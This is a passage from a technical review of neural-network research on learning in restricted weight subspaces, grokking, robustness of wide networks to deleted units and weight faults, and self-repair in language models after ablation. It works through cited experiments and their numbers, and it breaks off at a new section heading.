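A network can learn in far fewer directions when an experimenter selects them than when they are chosen at random. Larsen and colleagues trained a network normally, applied PCA to the path its weights took, then returned to the starting weights and trained again within the leading directions. They needed 20 to 60 directions to match full accuracy in networks with between 20,500 and 272,500 parameters. Xu finds the execution subspace in a similar way.

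The choice of directions can also make learning much harder. *Understanding Gradient Descent through the Training Jacobian* (2024) sorts directions by how strongly the final weights depend on the starting weights. Training worked with about 300 directions in which it mostly erases the effect of the starting weights, and with about 1,000 in which it amplifies that effect. With directions in which training leaves the starting values almost unchanged, the network needed about 4,000 to begin learning. The number of open directions is therefore a poor guide to whether a network can learn, unless the experimenter chose them at random.

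The size of the gradient along a direction is a poor guide to how useful that direction is for learning. *Gradient Descent Happens in a Tiny Subspace* (2018) reported that the gradient soon lies mostly along the few directions in which the loss curves most steeply, the leading eigenvectors of the Hessian. There are about as many of these directions as there are classes in the data. This suggested that learning might happen almost entirely within this dominant subspace.

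Song, Ahn and Yun (2025), in *Does SGD Really Happen in Tiny Subspaces?*, tested this on three networks, which classified digits, photographs and film reviews. They trained each one normally until about 95% of the gradient's length lay in the dominant subspace. They then kept only the dominant part of every update, and the training loss stopped falling. When they removed the dominant part instead, the loss fell as fast as in normal training. The networks still had much room to improve at that point, with training accuracy at only 53% on the photographs and 69% on the reviews.

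Their explanation is that the loss resembles a long valley with steep sides and a gently sloping floor. They illustrate this with the loss ½(1000x² + y²). At x = 0.01 and y = 0.5, the gradient is (10, 0.5), so its x-component is 99.9% of its length. Moving only along x can lower the loss from 0.175 to 0.125 at best, whereas moving only along y can lower it to 0.05.

In a real network, the noise from small batches keeps pushing the weights slightly up the valley's sides, where the gradient points mainly back towards the floor. When Song and colleagues computed the gradient over all the training data instead, it no longer aligned with the dominant subspace. Momentum and Adam also reduced the alignment, but keeping only the dominant part of their updates still stopped progress.

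The results of Song and colleagues are compatible with those of Larsen and colleagues. PCA finds the directions in which movement accumulates, which in this picture lie along the valley floor. Xu's execution subspace is therefore probably quite different from the dominant subspace, though both contain only a few directions.

Two later papers extend the finding. *BSFA* (2025) reports that rescaling the dominant part of the updates hardly changes the speed of learning, while rescaling the rest changes it markedly. *Accelerating Neural Network Training Along Sharp and Flat Directions* (2025) removes the dominant part from the first step. On a set of 5,000 photographs, this often matched or beat ordinary training in test accuracy, but training frequently diverged at larger learning rates. The steep directions may therefore contribute little to progress but still be needed for stability. All these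 experiments concern ordinary learning rather than recovery from ablation. Song and colleagues also left the effect on generalisation for later work.

### Grokking with three directions for attention

In *Gradient-Direction Sensitivity Reveals Linear-Centroid Coupling Hidden by Optimizer Trajectories* (April 2026), Xu returned to networks that learn a single operation modulo 97. Xu first looked for directions in the attention weights that strongly affect how the network responds to its inputs. For each pair of numbers, Xu computed a centroid, which is the gradient of the correct answer's score with respect to the embedded input. Xu then nudged the weights along a direction and compared the change in the centroids with the change from random nudges of the same size.

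Directions taken from recent AdamW updates had peak effects 3 to 9 times as large as random directions, and those taken from recent gradients had peak effects about 100 to 330 times as large. In a network learning four operations at once, the update directions had no larger effects than random ones, but directions from each task's own gradient had 20 to 45 times the random effect. Xu notes that part of the contrast is automatic, because the centroids and the loss gradient come from the same derivatives inside the network.

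To test whether grokking needs these directions, Xu either removed the three leading ones from the training of the attention weights or kept only those three, updating the set as training went on. The controls used three random directions, redrawn at every step. The embeddings, feed-forward layers and output layer trained normally. In one version, Xu projected the gradient before AdamW processed it, and in the other, the update that AdamW produced. The table gives the average number of steps to 98% held-out accuracy over three seeds.

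| Attention training | Addition, gradient projected | Addition, update projected | Multiplication, update projected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted | 3,358 | 3,342 | 3,208 |
| Chosen three directions removed | 3,300 | 2,758 | 2,942 |
| Only the chosen three kept | 1,525 | 1,683 | 1,692 |
| Random three directions removed | 3,358 | 3,417 | 3,208 |
| Only a random three kept | 1,425 | 1,467 | 1,567 |

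Projecting the gradient onto only three directions made grokking 2.2 times as fast when the directions were chosen and 2.4 times as fast when they were random. Removing the chosen three made almost no difference. The chosen directions had by far the largest measured effect on the network's responses, but they were neither necessary nor especially useful. Xu describes the speed-up as "rank-specific, not direction-specific", meaning it depends on how many directions remain, not which ones.

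Random directions did at least as well as chosen ones in all nine pairs of runs summarised in the table, so there is no sign that choosing the directions helped. Xu treats the difference as ordinary variation between seeds, which is reasonable with only three seeds. Without weight decay, neither the unrestricted network nor the two networks limited to three directions grokked within 8,000 steps, though Xu tried this with only one seed.

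### Projecting gradients and projecting updates

Only one result suggested that the choice of directions mattered, and it depended on where Xu applied the projection. Removing the chosen three directions sped up addition by a factor of 1.21 when Xu projected the update, but by a factor of only 1.02, or no real change, when Xu projected the gradient.

If the experimenter projects only the finished update, AdamW's running averages still contain the part of the gradient that the projection is meant to remove, and these averages affect the size and direction of later steps. Projecting the gradient first keeps that part out of the averages. Xu therefore regards the 1.21-fold speed-up as an artefact of the averages.

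Weight decay is another possible explanation. The finished update includes the decay, so projecting the update also removes the decay along the chosen directions, while projecting the gradient does not. None of Xu's runs separates the two effects. Xu also ran the gradient version only on addition, and so did not check the smaller and less consistent speed-up on multiplication, a factor of 1.09, in the same way.

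The projection should also have drastically affected the attention weights, because a random three-dimensional subspace keeps, on average, only about 0.5% of the length of a vector with 131,072 entries. With the update projected, the attention weights must have barely moved, yet the network grokked more than twice as fast as usual. With the gradient projected, Adam would restore most of the step's size but not its direction, so the attention weights would mostly drift at random while weight decay shrank them.

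In both versions, the attention weights learned very little from the gradient, so the speed-up may have nothing to do with having three directions. Perhaps the network groks faster whenever its attention weights hardly learn and the other layers learn the task instead. This is plausible for modular addition, which networks with a single hidden layer and no attention can also learn. Xu could check by freezing the attention weights. If the frozen network also grokked after about 1,450 steps, we should conclude that attention did not need training, rather than that three directions were enough.

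### Why did 16 fixed directions stop grokking?

In the single-task study, Xu found that no network grokked when the gradient of the entire network was limited to 16 fixed directions. The April experiment had a better result with only three directions, but it restricted only the attention parameters. About 159,000 parameters outside attention kept their full gradient, so most of the parameter space was still open.

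The experiments also differed in whether the directions stayed fixed. *Improving Neural Network Training in Low Dimensional Random Bases* (Gressmann, Eaton-Rosen and Luschi, 2020) isolated this factor by training networks in 250 random directions, either fixed or redrawn at every step.

| Network and data | Fixed directions | Redrawn directions | Unrestricted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | 80.0% | 93.9% | 98.3% |
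| Convolutional, MNIST | 88.9% | 97.2% | 99.4% |
| Convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 37.2% | 54.6% | 81.4% |

Redrawing the directions helps because no direction stays closed permanently. These networks have roughly 100,000 parameters, so 400 draws of 250 directions could in principle cover the whole space. With fixed directions, training converged faster but reached lower accuracy, as one would expect if it soon finds the best point in a small subspace.

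Redrawing probably explains less of the April result. At three new directions per step, the network had used fewer than 4,300 by the time it grokked, or about 3% of the dimensions of the attention weights. The chosen directions, which were not drawn at random, worked almost as well. More likely, these networks could still learn because their other layers were free to change.

The 16 fixed directions may have failed for different reasons in the main experiment and in the random-subspace control. In the main experiment, all 16 lay within the attention weights, and weight decay alone may have ruined the other layers. Sixteen directions may not have been too few, since Xu rebuilt the solution of a two-task network from seven directions taken from the full network's trajectory.

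In the control, the 16 random directions extended over every layer but were probably too few. At 3.8 dimensions per label, memorising 4,704 sums would take about 18,000 dimensions. The 3.8 figure is rough and comes from a different kind of network, but it suggests that 16 random directions could not even protect what the network had memorised from weight decay. Nobody has measured the intrinsic dimension of the rule for modular addition, which could be much lower.

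Four experiments would separate the explanations. Xu could restrict either the attention weights or all the parameters, using either fixed or redrawn random directions in each case. All four should use the same number of directions and start at the same step. If restricting only the attention weights never prevents grokking, but restricting all the parameters prevents it with both fixed and redrawn directions, the difference must come from the other layers.

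### Are any directions indispensable?

In the April results, random directions in the attention weights did as well as chosen ones, which counts against Xu's earlier view that grokking depends on specific directions, at least for those weights. Xu did not restrict the embeddings, feed-forward layers or output layer, so grokking may still depend on specific directions there.

The removal experiments also share a limitation, because the directions they removed changed during training. Song and colleagues recomputed the dominant subspace at every step, and Xu kept updating the three chosen directions, so a direction removed at one moment could become available again later. The experiments therefore show that a network can do without its leading directions at any given time, but not that it could lose a fixed set of them for the whole run. For the dominant subspace this difference may be small,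 since those directions change slowly, and *Accelerating Neural Network Training Along Sharp and Flat Directions* reports almost no difference when updating them only every 100 steps.

In the linear model, freezing the all-ones direction made a sum impossible to learn at any size, which shows why permanently closing a direction could matter more. The matching test on a grokking network would freeze the leading directions of an ordinary run, across all layers and from the start, and leave all other directions open. Repeating the test at several widths would show whether spare parameters protect a network against losing targeted directions as well as they do against losing random ones.

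## Do wider networks lose less when trained parts are deleted?

A network that can learn even when its parameters can't change in most directions may still need every part of the solution it finds. To test this, experimenters delete parts of the trained network and measure its performance again without retraining. Wider networks usually lose less performance than narrow ones when random units are deleted, but they lose more under some other kinds of damage.

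### Compressing the grokked networks

The networks behind the idea of spare routes look extremely fragile in such tests. Xu took trained two-task networks and tried to simplify the change that training had made to their weights. Xu tried undoing the smaller half of the change, rescaling all of it by 5%, and reducing its rank, which is the number of independent directions in a matrix. The change in each weight matrix has a rank of up to 128. Keeping only the 64 strongest directions left accuracy at about 1%, which is chance level, while keeping all 128 gave 99.6% on addition and 99.9% on multiplication. When Xu undid the smallest changes instead, accuracy began to recover only once 80% of the changes were kept.

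These tests may exaggerate the fragility, because they partly restore the random starting weights instead of deleting trained ones. Xu's weight decay shrinks the starting weights by 0.1% per step, so after 14,000 steps less than a millionth of their original size remains. A test that keeps only 95% of the change made by training uses 95% of each trained weight plus 5% of its starting value. This could do a lot of damage if the starting weights were much larger than the trained ones, which is plausible after such strong decay.

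The rank test has the same problem. The change in a matrix is its final value minus its starting value, and a random starting matrix has full rank. The change would therefore have a rank close to 128 even if the trained matrix had a rank of only 10. A fairer test would reduce the rank of the trained matrices themselves, or set their smallest weights to zero. It would also compare networks of several widths, since Xu's networks all have 128 activations per position.

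### Deleting units from networks that memorise

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, deleted units from three kinds of image classifier, trained on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, by setting each unit's output to zero. They shuffled part of the labels for some networks, which forces a network to memorise. They deleted a growing share of the units in ten random orders and measured accuracy on the training images, because no network can generalise from random labels.

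As units were deleted, networks trained on shuffled labels lost accuracy sooner than networks trained on the true ones. Deleting units tests only directions aligned with single units, so Morcos and colleagues also added random noise to all units at once, and found the same pattern. They suggest that memorising takes up more of a network's capacity, so a random deletion is more likely to remove something the network uses. This agrees with Li and colleagues' finding that networks need far more dimensions to learn random labels than real ones.

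The pattern also held among 200 networks with the same design, trained on the same correctly labelled images. The five that generalised best withstood deletions better than the five that generalised worst. The networks differed in learning rate, starting weights and image order, so the learning rate may have influenced both generalisation and robustness.

Dropout gave only limited protection. Morcos and colleagues silenced 10%, 20% or 30% of the units at random during training. The trained networks tolerated deletions up to roughly that share, but beyond it the memorising networks deteriorated much faster. A network can withstand 20% dropout by storing just enough copies of what it has memorised, and training doesn't reward it for storing more.

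Targeted deletions reverse the ranking. *Detecting Memorization in ReLU Networks* (2018) found that networks that had not memorised were hurt most by losing the activation directions that carried most of the variation between inputs. Such a network relies on a few directions, which random deletions mostly miss and targeted deletions remove, as in the linear model.

Average accuracy can also hide damage. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) reports that some single units matter a lot for particular classes but little for overall accuracy. In a task with a thousand equally common classes, accuracy on one class could fall to zero and lower the average by at most 0.1 percentage points.

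### Deleting whole layers

The effect of deleting a layer depends heavily on how the layers are connected. *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks* (2016) compares two image classifiers on CIFAR-10. In VGG, each layer feeds only the next one, and accuracy fell to chance whichever layer the experimenters deleted. In a residual network with 110 layers, grouped into 54 modules, deleting one module barely changed accuracy. A 200-layer residual network on ImageNet gave similar results, although deleting a module that reduces the image's resolution lowered accuracy more.

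A residual module adds f(x) to its input x, so if an experimenter deletes f, the next module still receives x. A plain layer passes on only f(x), so deleting it gives the next layer a kind of input it was not trained on.

The 2016 paper attributes the robustness to the number of paths through the network. A signal can pass through or around each of the 54 modules, which makes 2⁵⁴ possible paths, and deleting one module removes only half of them. *Highway and Residual Networks learn Unrolled Iterative Estimation* (2016) instead proposes that successive layers refine the same estimate, so deleting one leaves the estimate slightly rougher. Deleting modules that change the format of the representation does more harm, which fits this explanation because the other modules only adjust the representation.

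Neither explanation depends on spare parameters. The two networks also differ in depth, so the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of size. Deleting modules from residual networks of the same depth but different widths would be a better test.

### Removable units and duplicated units

Casper, Boix and colleagues (2019), in *Frivolous Units*, varied network width from a quarter of the standard number of units to four times that number. They distinguished two kinds of surplus. A prunable unit can be deleted with little effect on the network's output, while a redundant unit has activity equal to a weighted sum of other units' activities. To measure prunability, they deleted a given percentage of units at random and counted how many test images kept the same predicted label.

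In two families of ImageNet classifiers, prunability grew faster than network size, while redundancy roughly kept pace with it. The wider networks therefore changed fewer answers when the same share of units was deleted.

Width did not always help this much. Casper and colleagues trained two sets of CIFAR-10 networks that differed only in the spread of their random starting weights. In one set, the wider networks withstood random deletions much better than the narrow ones. In the other, width gave much less protection but made the units' activities more strongly correlated. Accuracy held up as width increased in both sets, so good accuracy in a wide network doesn't show whether the extra width has mainly added protection against deletions or correlation between units.

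If two copies of a unit share the outgoing weight equally, deleting one halves their joint effect, but an uneven split can make the damage far worse. Suppose a narrow network has a unit with an outgoing weight of 2, and a wider network has two copies of this unit with outgoing weights of 51 and −49. Together, the copies have the same effect as the original, because 51 − 49 = 2. But deleting one copy leaves a weight of −49 or 51 instead of 2, which makes the output badly wrong.

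Weight decay works against such solutions. It penalises the sum of squared weights, which is 5,002 for this pair but only 2 if each copy has a weight of 1.

### Random groups that work like whole networks

Doimo, Glielmo and colleagues (2021), in *Redundant representations help generalization in wide neural networks*, found a more useful form of redundancy. They kept a random group of units in the last hidden layer of a wide network and set the layer's other units to zero, testing 500 random groups of each size. Above a critical size, a group performed about as well as a separately trained network whose last hidden layer was the same size as the group.

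| Task | Units in last hidden layer | Critical group size |
|---|---|---|
| Odd or even digit (MNIST) | 512 | about 50 |
| CIFAR-10 | 512 | about 100 |
| CIFAR-100 | 1,024 | about 200 |

Doimo and colleagues measured how much each group's test error exceeded that of 20 wide networks combined. Beyond the critical size, this excess shrank in proportion to one over the square root of the group's size, the same rate at which the error in an average of independent measurements shrinks. On CIFAR-10, cutting the layer from 512 units to 128 should therefore only double the excess error. Below the critical size, the error rises faster with each further deletion.

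Groups above the critical size have three signatures:

1. They classify almost all the training examples correctly.
2. Weighted sums of their activations reproduce the activations of the whole layer almost exactly.
3. The small errors in this reproduction are uncorrelated between units, which suggests that they are noise and not features the group has missed.

*An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* (Doimo, 2025) relates the critical size to the smallest width at which a whole network can fit its training data. If the task determines this width, a wider network can lose a larger share of its units. With a critical size of 100, a layer of 512 units could lose about 80% of them and, by extrapolation, a layer of 2,048 could lose about 95%.

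This redundancy appeared only when the network was trained with weight decay and training continued after the whole network had fitted its data. Without weight decay, the excess error did not follow the square-root rule, and the errors in reproducing the layer remained correlated. The CIFAR-10 network reached zero training error around epoch 160, but groups of 128 and 256 units needed up to 20 more epochs.

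The network also has to be wide relative to the task. The widest ImageNet network had 8,192 units in its last hidden layer but still misclassified about 8% of its training images. Even groups of 4,096 units could not reproduce the whole layer. Widening only the last layer of a network that was too narrow elsewhere did not make that layer redundant.

Deleting random units does relatively little harm in the last hidden layer, because it shrinks all the class scores by roughly the same factor and so rarely changes which score is highest. In earlier layers, the weakened signal still has to pass through later layers, which is why the experiments on dropout stability rescaled the remaining units.

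Xu's grokked networks fit their training data and use weight decay, so they meet both training conditions. But they have only 128 final activations for 97 possible answers. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, a single working group needed about 200 units. The tasks are very different, but Xu's networks may be too narrow to contain several working groups.

### Random errors in the stored weights

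In *From Arithmetic to Logic*, Bacellar, Chemudupati and colleagues (2026) found that wider networks lost more accuracy under simulated memory faults. Their networks had one hidden layer and stored each parameter as a 32-bit floating-point number. To simulate the faults, they flipped bits in these numbers, each with the same probability, and repeated each test about 100 times. With one bit in 100,000 flipped on average, a network with 1,024 hidden units lost nearly 40% of its accuracy on MNIST, while one with 64 remained robust.

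With 784 input pixels and ten outputs, the wide network has about 814,000 parameters, compared with 51,000 for the narrow one. It therefore also had many more bit flips, about 260 on average compared with 16.

Most flips do little harm, but a few can change a weight enormously. A floating-point number has an exponent, as in scientific notation, and flipping the exponent's highest bit can multiply a small weight by 2¹²⁸, or about 3 × 10³⁸. The narrow network has an average of 0.5 such flips, and the wide one has 8. Some of these are harmless too, because a huge negative weight into a hidden unit only switches that unit off, and a weight from a black pixel has no effect if black counts as zero. If about a fifth of the pixels in an image are not black, at least one harmful flip would affect roughly half of all images in the wide network and 5% in the narrow one. This rough estimate is in line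 with the reported losses.

Bacellar and colleagues give another explanation. Flips shift the weights in a consistent direction on average, and these shifts add up over a unit's n inputs. They argue that the squared error grows as n² while the signal grows only as n, so wider layers do worse. But the signal also grows as n² when squared, so the argument does not show that wide layers are at a disadvantage. The number of catastrophic flips is a simpler explanation.

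Their results for binary networks, whose weights are all +1 or −1, also support this. Flipping a bit changes a weight by only 2, and these networks remained usable at error rates up to about one in 1,000, about 100 times the rate at which the floating-point networks collapsed. Comparing binary networks of different widths would show whether wide networks still do worse when no single error can be huge.

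### How the amount of damage is counted

These results are consistent because the experiments define equal damage differently. Suppose a layer's output is the sum of contributions from W units. The contributions average 1/W of the output and vary between units by about that much.

| Damage | 64 units | 1,024 units |
|---|---|---|
| Delete 10 random units | 16% of the output lost | 1% lost |
| Delete a random half and double the rest | typical error of 12.5% | typical error of 3% |
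| Give each unit a 0.1% chance of a fault that ruins the whole output | 6% chance of ruin | 64% chance of ruin |

A wide layer does better than a narrow one when both lose the same number of units, because each of its units contributes less. It also does better when both lose the same fraction and the experimenter rescales the remaining units, because chance differences between units average out. It does far worse when the units in both layers have the same fault rate.

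A fixed fault rate also affects the same fraction of units at every width, on average. The wide layer does worse because a single fault can outweigh all the intact units, and a layer with more units is more likely to contain such a fault. If faults only set units to zero, both layers would lose about 0.1% of their output on average. Deleting a part removes at most what it contributed, whereas corrupting it can add an error of almost any size.

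The model also assumes that many units do the same job. Without redundancy, even a small deletion can remove something that no other unit supplies.

### Easy and hard tasks

The difficulty of the task can matter more than width. In *Task complexity shapes internal representations and robustness in neural networks*, Jankowski, Radicchi and colleagues (2025) trained networks with one hidden layer of 64 units to tell two digits apart. The easy pair was 0 and 7, and the hard pair was 7 and 9, which look more alike. Accuracy was above 98% on both pairs. They then damaged the networks in several ways without retraining, and averaged the results over 100 networks for each pair.

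Setting the smallest weights to zero reduced accuracy much sooner on the hard pair than on the easy one, and random noise in the weights also did more harm on the hard pair. When Jankowski and colleagues replaced every weight with its sign, +1 or −1, accuracy on the hard pair fell to chance, while networks for the easy pair still worked fairly well. They also reduced the rank of the trained weight matrices directly, which avoids the problem with Xu's test. Keeping the two strongest directions in each matrix was enough for the easy pair but not for the hard one.

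Networks with 32 and 128 hidden units showed similar trends, so a fourfold change in width made less difference than the choice of digits. An easy task may leave more of the network unused. But 0 and 7 also differ in many pixels, so the network may score the correct answer well above any other, and it can then tolerate larger errors even if it uses all its parts. Measuring this gap in scores before the damage would help distinguish the two explanations.

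Jankowski and colleagues also tested individual layers of a DistilBERT model trained to recognise names. Removing small weights from the early layers did more damage than removing them from the late ones, perhaps because later layers can amplify an early error. The residual connections may also have protected the late layers.

### Redundancy in networks that learn modular addition

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, examined what neurons do in networks that add a and b modulo n. The input to a typical neuron follows a wave that repeats a whole number of times as a or b runs from 0 to n − 1. Neurons with the same frequency form a cluster. In an idealised network with m frequencies, the score for a possible answer k is

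h(k) = cos(2πf₁(k − a − b)/n) + … + cos(2πfₘ(k − a − b)/n)

At the correct answer every cosine equals 1, so the score is m. At wrong answers the cosines partly cancel.

If n is prime, a single frequency is enough to give the correct answer the highest score. But for n = 97, the second-highest score is 99.8% as large, so a very small error could change which answer ranks first. More frequencies widen the gap, and McCracken and colleagues prove that the number needed for a clear lead grows only with the logarithm of n. By their formula, when n = 97, four random frequencies give at least a 50% chance that the correct answer leads all others by more than a tenth of the maximum score.

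A network that loses a frequency may therefore still get every answer right, but by a smaller margin. The frequency would look unnecessary if only accuracy were measured, but the higher loss would show that the network had become more fragile.

McCracken and colleagues deleted neurons cluster by cluster from a network trained on addition modulo 91. Two of its clusters contained four neurons each, with mixtures of several frequencies. Deleting all of either cluster had little effect on accuracy. This is direct evidence of nearly spare parts, but only from one network.

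Extra width seems to add neurons to clusters more than it adds frequencies. In networks of 128 to about 8,000 neurons, the number of frequencies stayed within the logarithmic limit, so most neurons in the wide networks must share a frequency with many others or be inactive. Neurons in a cluster are not exact copies, because their waves peak at different numbers, but a large cluster could probably lose some of them safely. Deeper networks also repeated first-layer calculations in later layers. McCracken and colleagues compare this repetition to an error-correcting code, but their evidence is lower loss and larger margins rather than survival after deletion.

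McCracken and colleagues also multiplied every weight attached to a cluster's neurons by a random factor, typically between 0.8 and 1.25, and the loss remained stable. But Xu's two-task networks fell to chance when Xu scaled the weight changes by 5%. McCracken and colleagues used a simpler network with one task and disturbed one cluster at a time. Even so, solutions to modular addition need not be as fragile as they appeared in Xu's tests, which makes it more likely that the restored starting weights caused much of the damage.

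## How do language models compensate for a deleted part without retraining?

When a language model compensates for a deleted part, the remaining parts change their output, whereas in a redundant wide layer their output stays the same. Much of this compensation may come from parts that were already counteracting the deleted one, so it isn't necessarily evidence of spare parts.

### Choosing a replacement value

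A transformer keeps a list of numbers for each word position, called the residual stream. Every attention head and feed-forward layer reads from this stream and adds its output to it. Later layers need every number in the list, so an experimenter who deletes a head has to replace the head's output with other values.

To delete a head, researchers usually replace its output with zero, its average output over many prompts, or its output on a different prompt. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that zero is arbitrary, because nothing in training makes it a neutral value. Suppose a head outputs 5 on prompts about France and 4 on all others. Setting it to zero removes the signal about France, which is worth 1, and the 4 that later layers always receive. An output from another prompt is more realistic but depends on which prompt the experimenter picks, so McGrath and colleagues averaged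 their results over 15 alternatives.

### Direct and total effects

A language model calculates the logit, or score, of each possible next word from the final residual stream. Since the stream is a sum, each part's output adds an amount, called the part's direct effect, to the logit of the correct word. The part's total effect is the change in that logit when the experimenter deletes the part and lets all later layers recompute their outputs.

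Suppose head A adds 2.0 to the correct logit and head B adds 0.1. When A is missing, B adds 1.7 instead.

| Deleted | Correct logit from A and B | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.1 | – |
| A | 1.7 | 0.4 |
| B | 2.0 | 0.1 |
| A and B | 0 | 2.1 |

A's direct effect was 2.0, but deleting A caused a loss of only 0.4, so B must have restored 1.6. The joint deletion also shows B's role, because it caused a loss of 2.1, while the losses from the separate deletions add up to only 0.5. Total effects alone make A look unimportant and B almost useless.

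This comparison works best in later layers. An early head may add nothing directly to the logit but still supply information that every later layer needs, so its total effect can be much larger than its direct effect.

### Backup heads and the Hydra effect

The first findings date from 2022 and 2023. Researchers mapped how GPT-2 Small, a model with 124 million parameters, completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". They measured success by the margin, which is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Three attention heads, called name movers, copy "Mary" to the output. The researchers also found eight backup heads that contribute more when the name movers are deleted.

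Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) returned to this circuit in *Conditional Co-Ablation*. When they deleted all three name movers, the margin fell only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the combined direct effect of the eight backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. When they also held the backup heads at their normal outputs, the margin fell by a further 0.57, so the backups' response does help to preserve the answer. As a group, though, these heads were already contributing before the deletion.

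McGrath and colleagues found that a language model can also compensate for the loss of a whole layer, which they called the Hydra effect. They deleted each layer of their 7-billion-parameter model in turn on 1,209 factual prompts. When they deleted a middle layer, changes in later layers restored about 70% of the lost logit. Some of this came from attention layers that added more to the correct answer's logit. The rest came from feed-forward layers that normally lower the leading answer's logit and now lowered it less. After deletions at layer 23 of 32, almost all the compensation came from these feed-forward layers.

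"Interpretability in the Wild", which mapped the GPT-2 circuit, suggested that dropout may have caused the heads to develop backups for each other. McGrath and colleagues found compensation in a model trained without dropout, so dropout is not necessary. They suggest that gradient descent may occasionally break parts of a network during training, which would favour networks with backups, but they did not test this.

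### Normalisation and opposing neurons

In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda deleted individual attention heads in several models running on ordinary text. They focused on the 2% of words where each head had its largest direct effect. Compensation was common but very uneven. Deleting the same head could lower the correct word's logit by nearly the head's full direct effect in one case and raise it in another.

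Part of the compensation came from normalisation, the step that divides the final residual stream by its size. Deleting a head usually makes the stream smaller, so every remaining contribution is divided by a smaller number and ends up slightly larger. Suppose the correct logit is 15, the deleted head supplied 0.5 of it, and normalisation scales the rest up by 2%. The remaining 14.5 becomes 14.79, so the logit falls by only 0.21. Normalisation has offset more than half of the loss, although no other part has changed its output. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation offsets about 30% of a head's direct effect on average, but they treat this as a rough figure.

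Rushing and Nanda also found neurons that counteract attention heads. Suppose a head adds 1.0 to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7. Deleting the head removes both contributions, so the logit falls by only 0.3. In a Llama model with 7 billion parameters, the most helpful neuron offset at least 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. Which neuron helped most depended on the prompt. In a smaller model, no neuron was among the ten most helpful for more than 16% of words. They concluded that self-repair was unlikely to have a single explanation.

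### Deletion as a dose

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that it does have one. They asked four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true or false. Each true statement had a false partner that differed only in the fact it asserted. In each model, they found a core of one or two neurons that carries 53–57% of the effect on the verdict.

Instead of only switching the core off, they set its activation to a range of values and expressed each one as a dose:

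λ = 2(m − v) / Δ

Here v is the value they set, m is the midpoint between the core's normal activations on the two partner statements, and Δ is its activation on the partner minus its activation on the original. At λ = 1 the core is intact. At λ = 0 it carries no information about which statement it is processing, and at λ = −1 it has the partner's value.

Ordinary deletion also applies a dose on this scale, but the experimenter doesn't choose its size. Suppose a core neuron's activation is 3 on a true statement and 1 on its false partner. Setting it to zero gives λ = −2 for the true statement, which pushes the signal beyond the partner's value, and λ = 2 for the false one, which doubles the normal signal instead of removing it.

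At each dose, Ahmad and colleagues measured how much various later directions contributed to the correct verdict. A direction here is a single neuron or a fixed pattern in the output of a head or layer. To measure its contribution E, they replaced its activation with the value it takes on the partner statement, with the core at a matching dose, and recorded how far the verdict's margin fell. For most directions, the contribution followed a straight line:

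E(λ) = own + γλ

The constant "own" is the direction's contribution when the core carries no signal, and the slope γ is how much that contribution changes with the core's signal. In Mistral, for example, one neuron has an own value and a slope of about −0.4 each. On the line, its contribution is −0.8 in the intact model, −0.4 at λ = 0 and about zero at λ = −1. This neuron normally pushes the model away from the correct verdict, and this effect shrinks as the core's signal weakens. A deletion that happened to bring λ to 0 would raise the neuron's contribution by 0.4, which would look like self-repair.

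Ahmad and colleagues tested 81 later directions and found that 68 had slopes reliably different from zero. They call the 52 with negative slopes counterweights and the 16 with positive slopes relays. Of the remaining 13, seven had slopes near zero and six narrowly missed the threshold for significance. They had chosen the directions for their links to words such as "true" and "wrong", so the ratio of counterweights to relays may not hold elsewhere in these models.

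### Why the dose law suggests a standing opposition

The measured responses were gradual, whereas a spare part that switches on after a failure should do little until the core's signal falls far enough, then respond sharply. Ahmad and colleagues fitted each line to three doses and then tested two more in between. The typical prediction was off by about 9% of the direction's full range.

The connections also exist before any intervention. The more closely a direction's input weights matched the core's output, the steeper its slope tended to be, with rank correlations of 0.55 to 0.82 in the four models. This supports the idea that deletion releases an opposition already present in the weights. The match predicts the slope's approximate size but not its sign.

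The law also held for much of the older GPT-2 circuit. Ahmad and colleagues varied two name movers and measured the responses of the circuit's ten heads in later layers. Seven fit the law, all with negative slopes. The steepest slope, −0.89, belonged to a head already known to lower the logit of whichever word the model is about to produce. The next steepest was −0.13. Two other heads barely responded. The last had a curved response, which became straight when the researchers varied the strongest opposing head together with the name movers.

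Normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the response in these experiments. This does not contradict the earlier estimate of 30%, because Ahmad and colleagues checked one prominent neuron in each of three models and swapped activations rather than deleting them. Deletion usually shrinks the residual stream, but a swap need not.

The law mostly fails beyond λ = −1, where the responses level off and only ten of the 68 directions stayed on their lines. Setting a neuron to zero often falls outside the tested range. If the neuron's activations on both statements have the same sign, zero can't lie between them, so deletion gives a dose beyond 1 or −1. Within the range, the straight line is only an approximation. Joining neighbouring measurements predicted responses at the held-out doses with about a quarter of the straight line's squared error.

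### Can a counterweight also be a backup?

A direction with a negative slope contributes more as the core weakens, but it doesn't necessarily oppose the correct answer. One counterweight in Mistral, a pattern in an attention head's output, has an own value of 0.30 and a slope of −0.08. It adds 0.22 in the intact model and 0.38 at λ = −1, so it supports the correct verdict throughout, and more strongly when the core fails. This could reasonably be called a backup that is always partly on. The same description fits the eight backup heads in GPT-2 Small, whose combined contribution rose from 0.57 to 1.68.

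The dose law is therefore good evidence against parts that stay idle until something fails, but weaker evidence against backups in general. For spare capacity, the type of compensation matters, because a head that adds more after a deletion gives the model a second source of the answer, while a neuron that only subtracts less does not.

In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) measured the two mechanisms separately in GPT-2 XL, a larger version of GPT-2, on the same name task. They deleted the ten heads that contributed most to retrieving the correct name, and the rest of the model restored 0.97 logits. Heads known to suppress the answer accounted for 0.32 of this by subtracting less. Other heads and feed-forward layers accounted for 0.51, and normalisation accounted for most of the remainder. The 0.51 is an upper estimate for true backups, because it would also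 include the effect of any opposing neurons outside the known suppressors. Both mechanisms probably operate in this model.

### When either of two parts is enough

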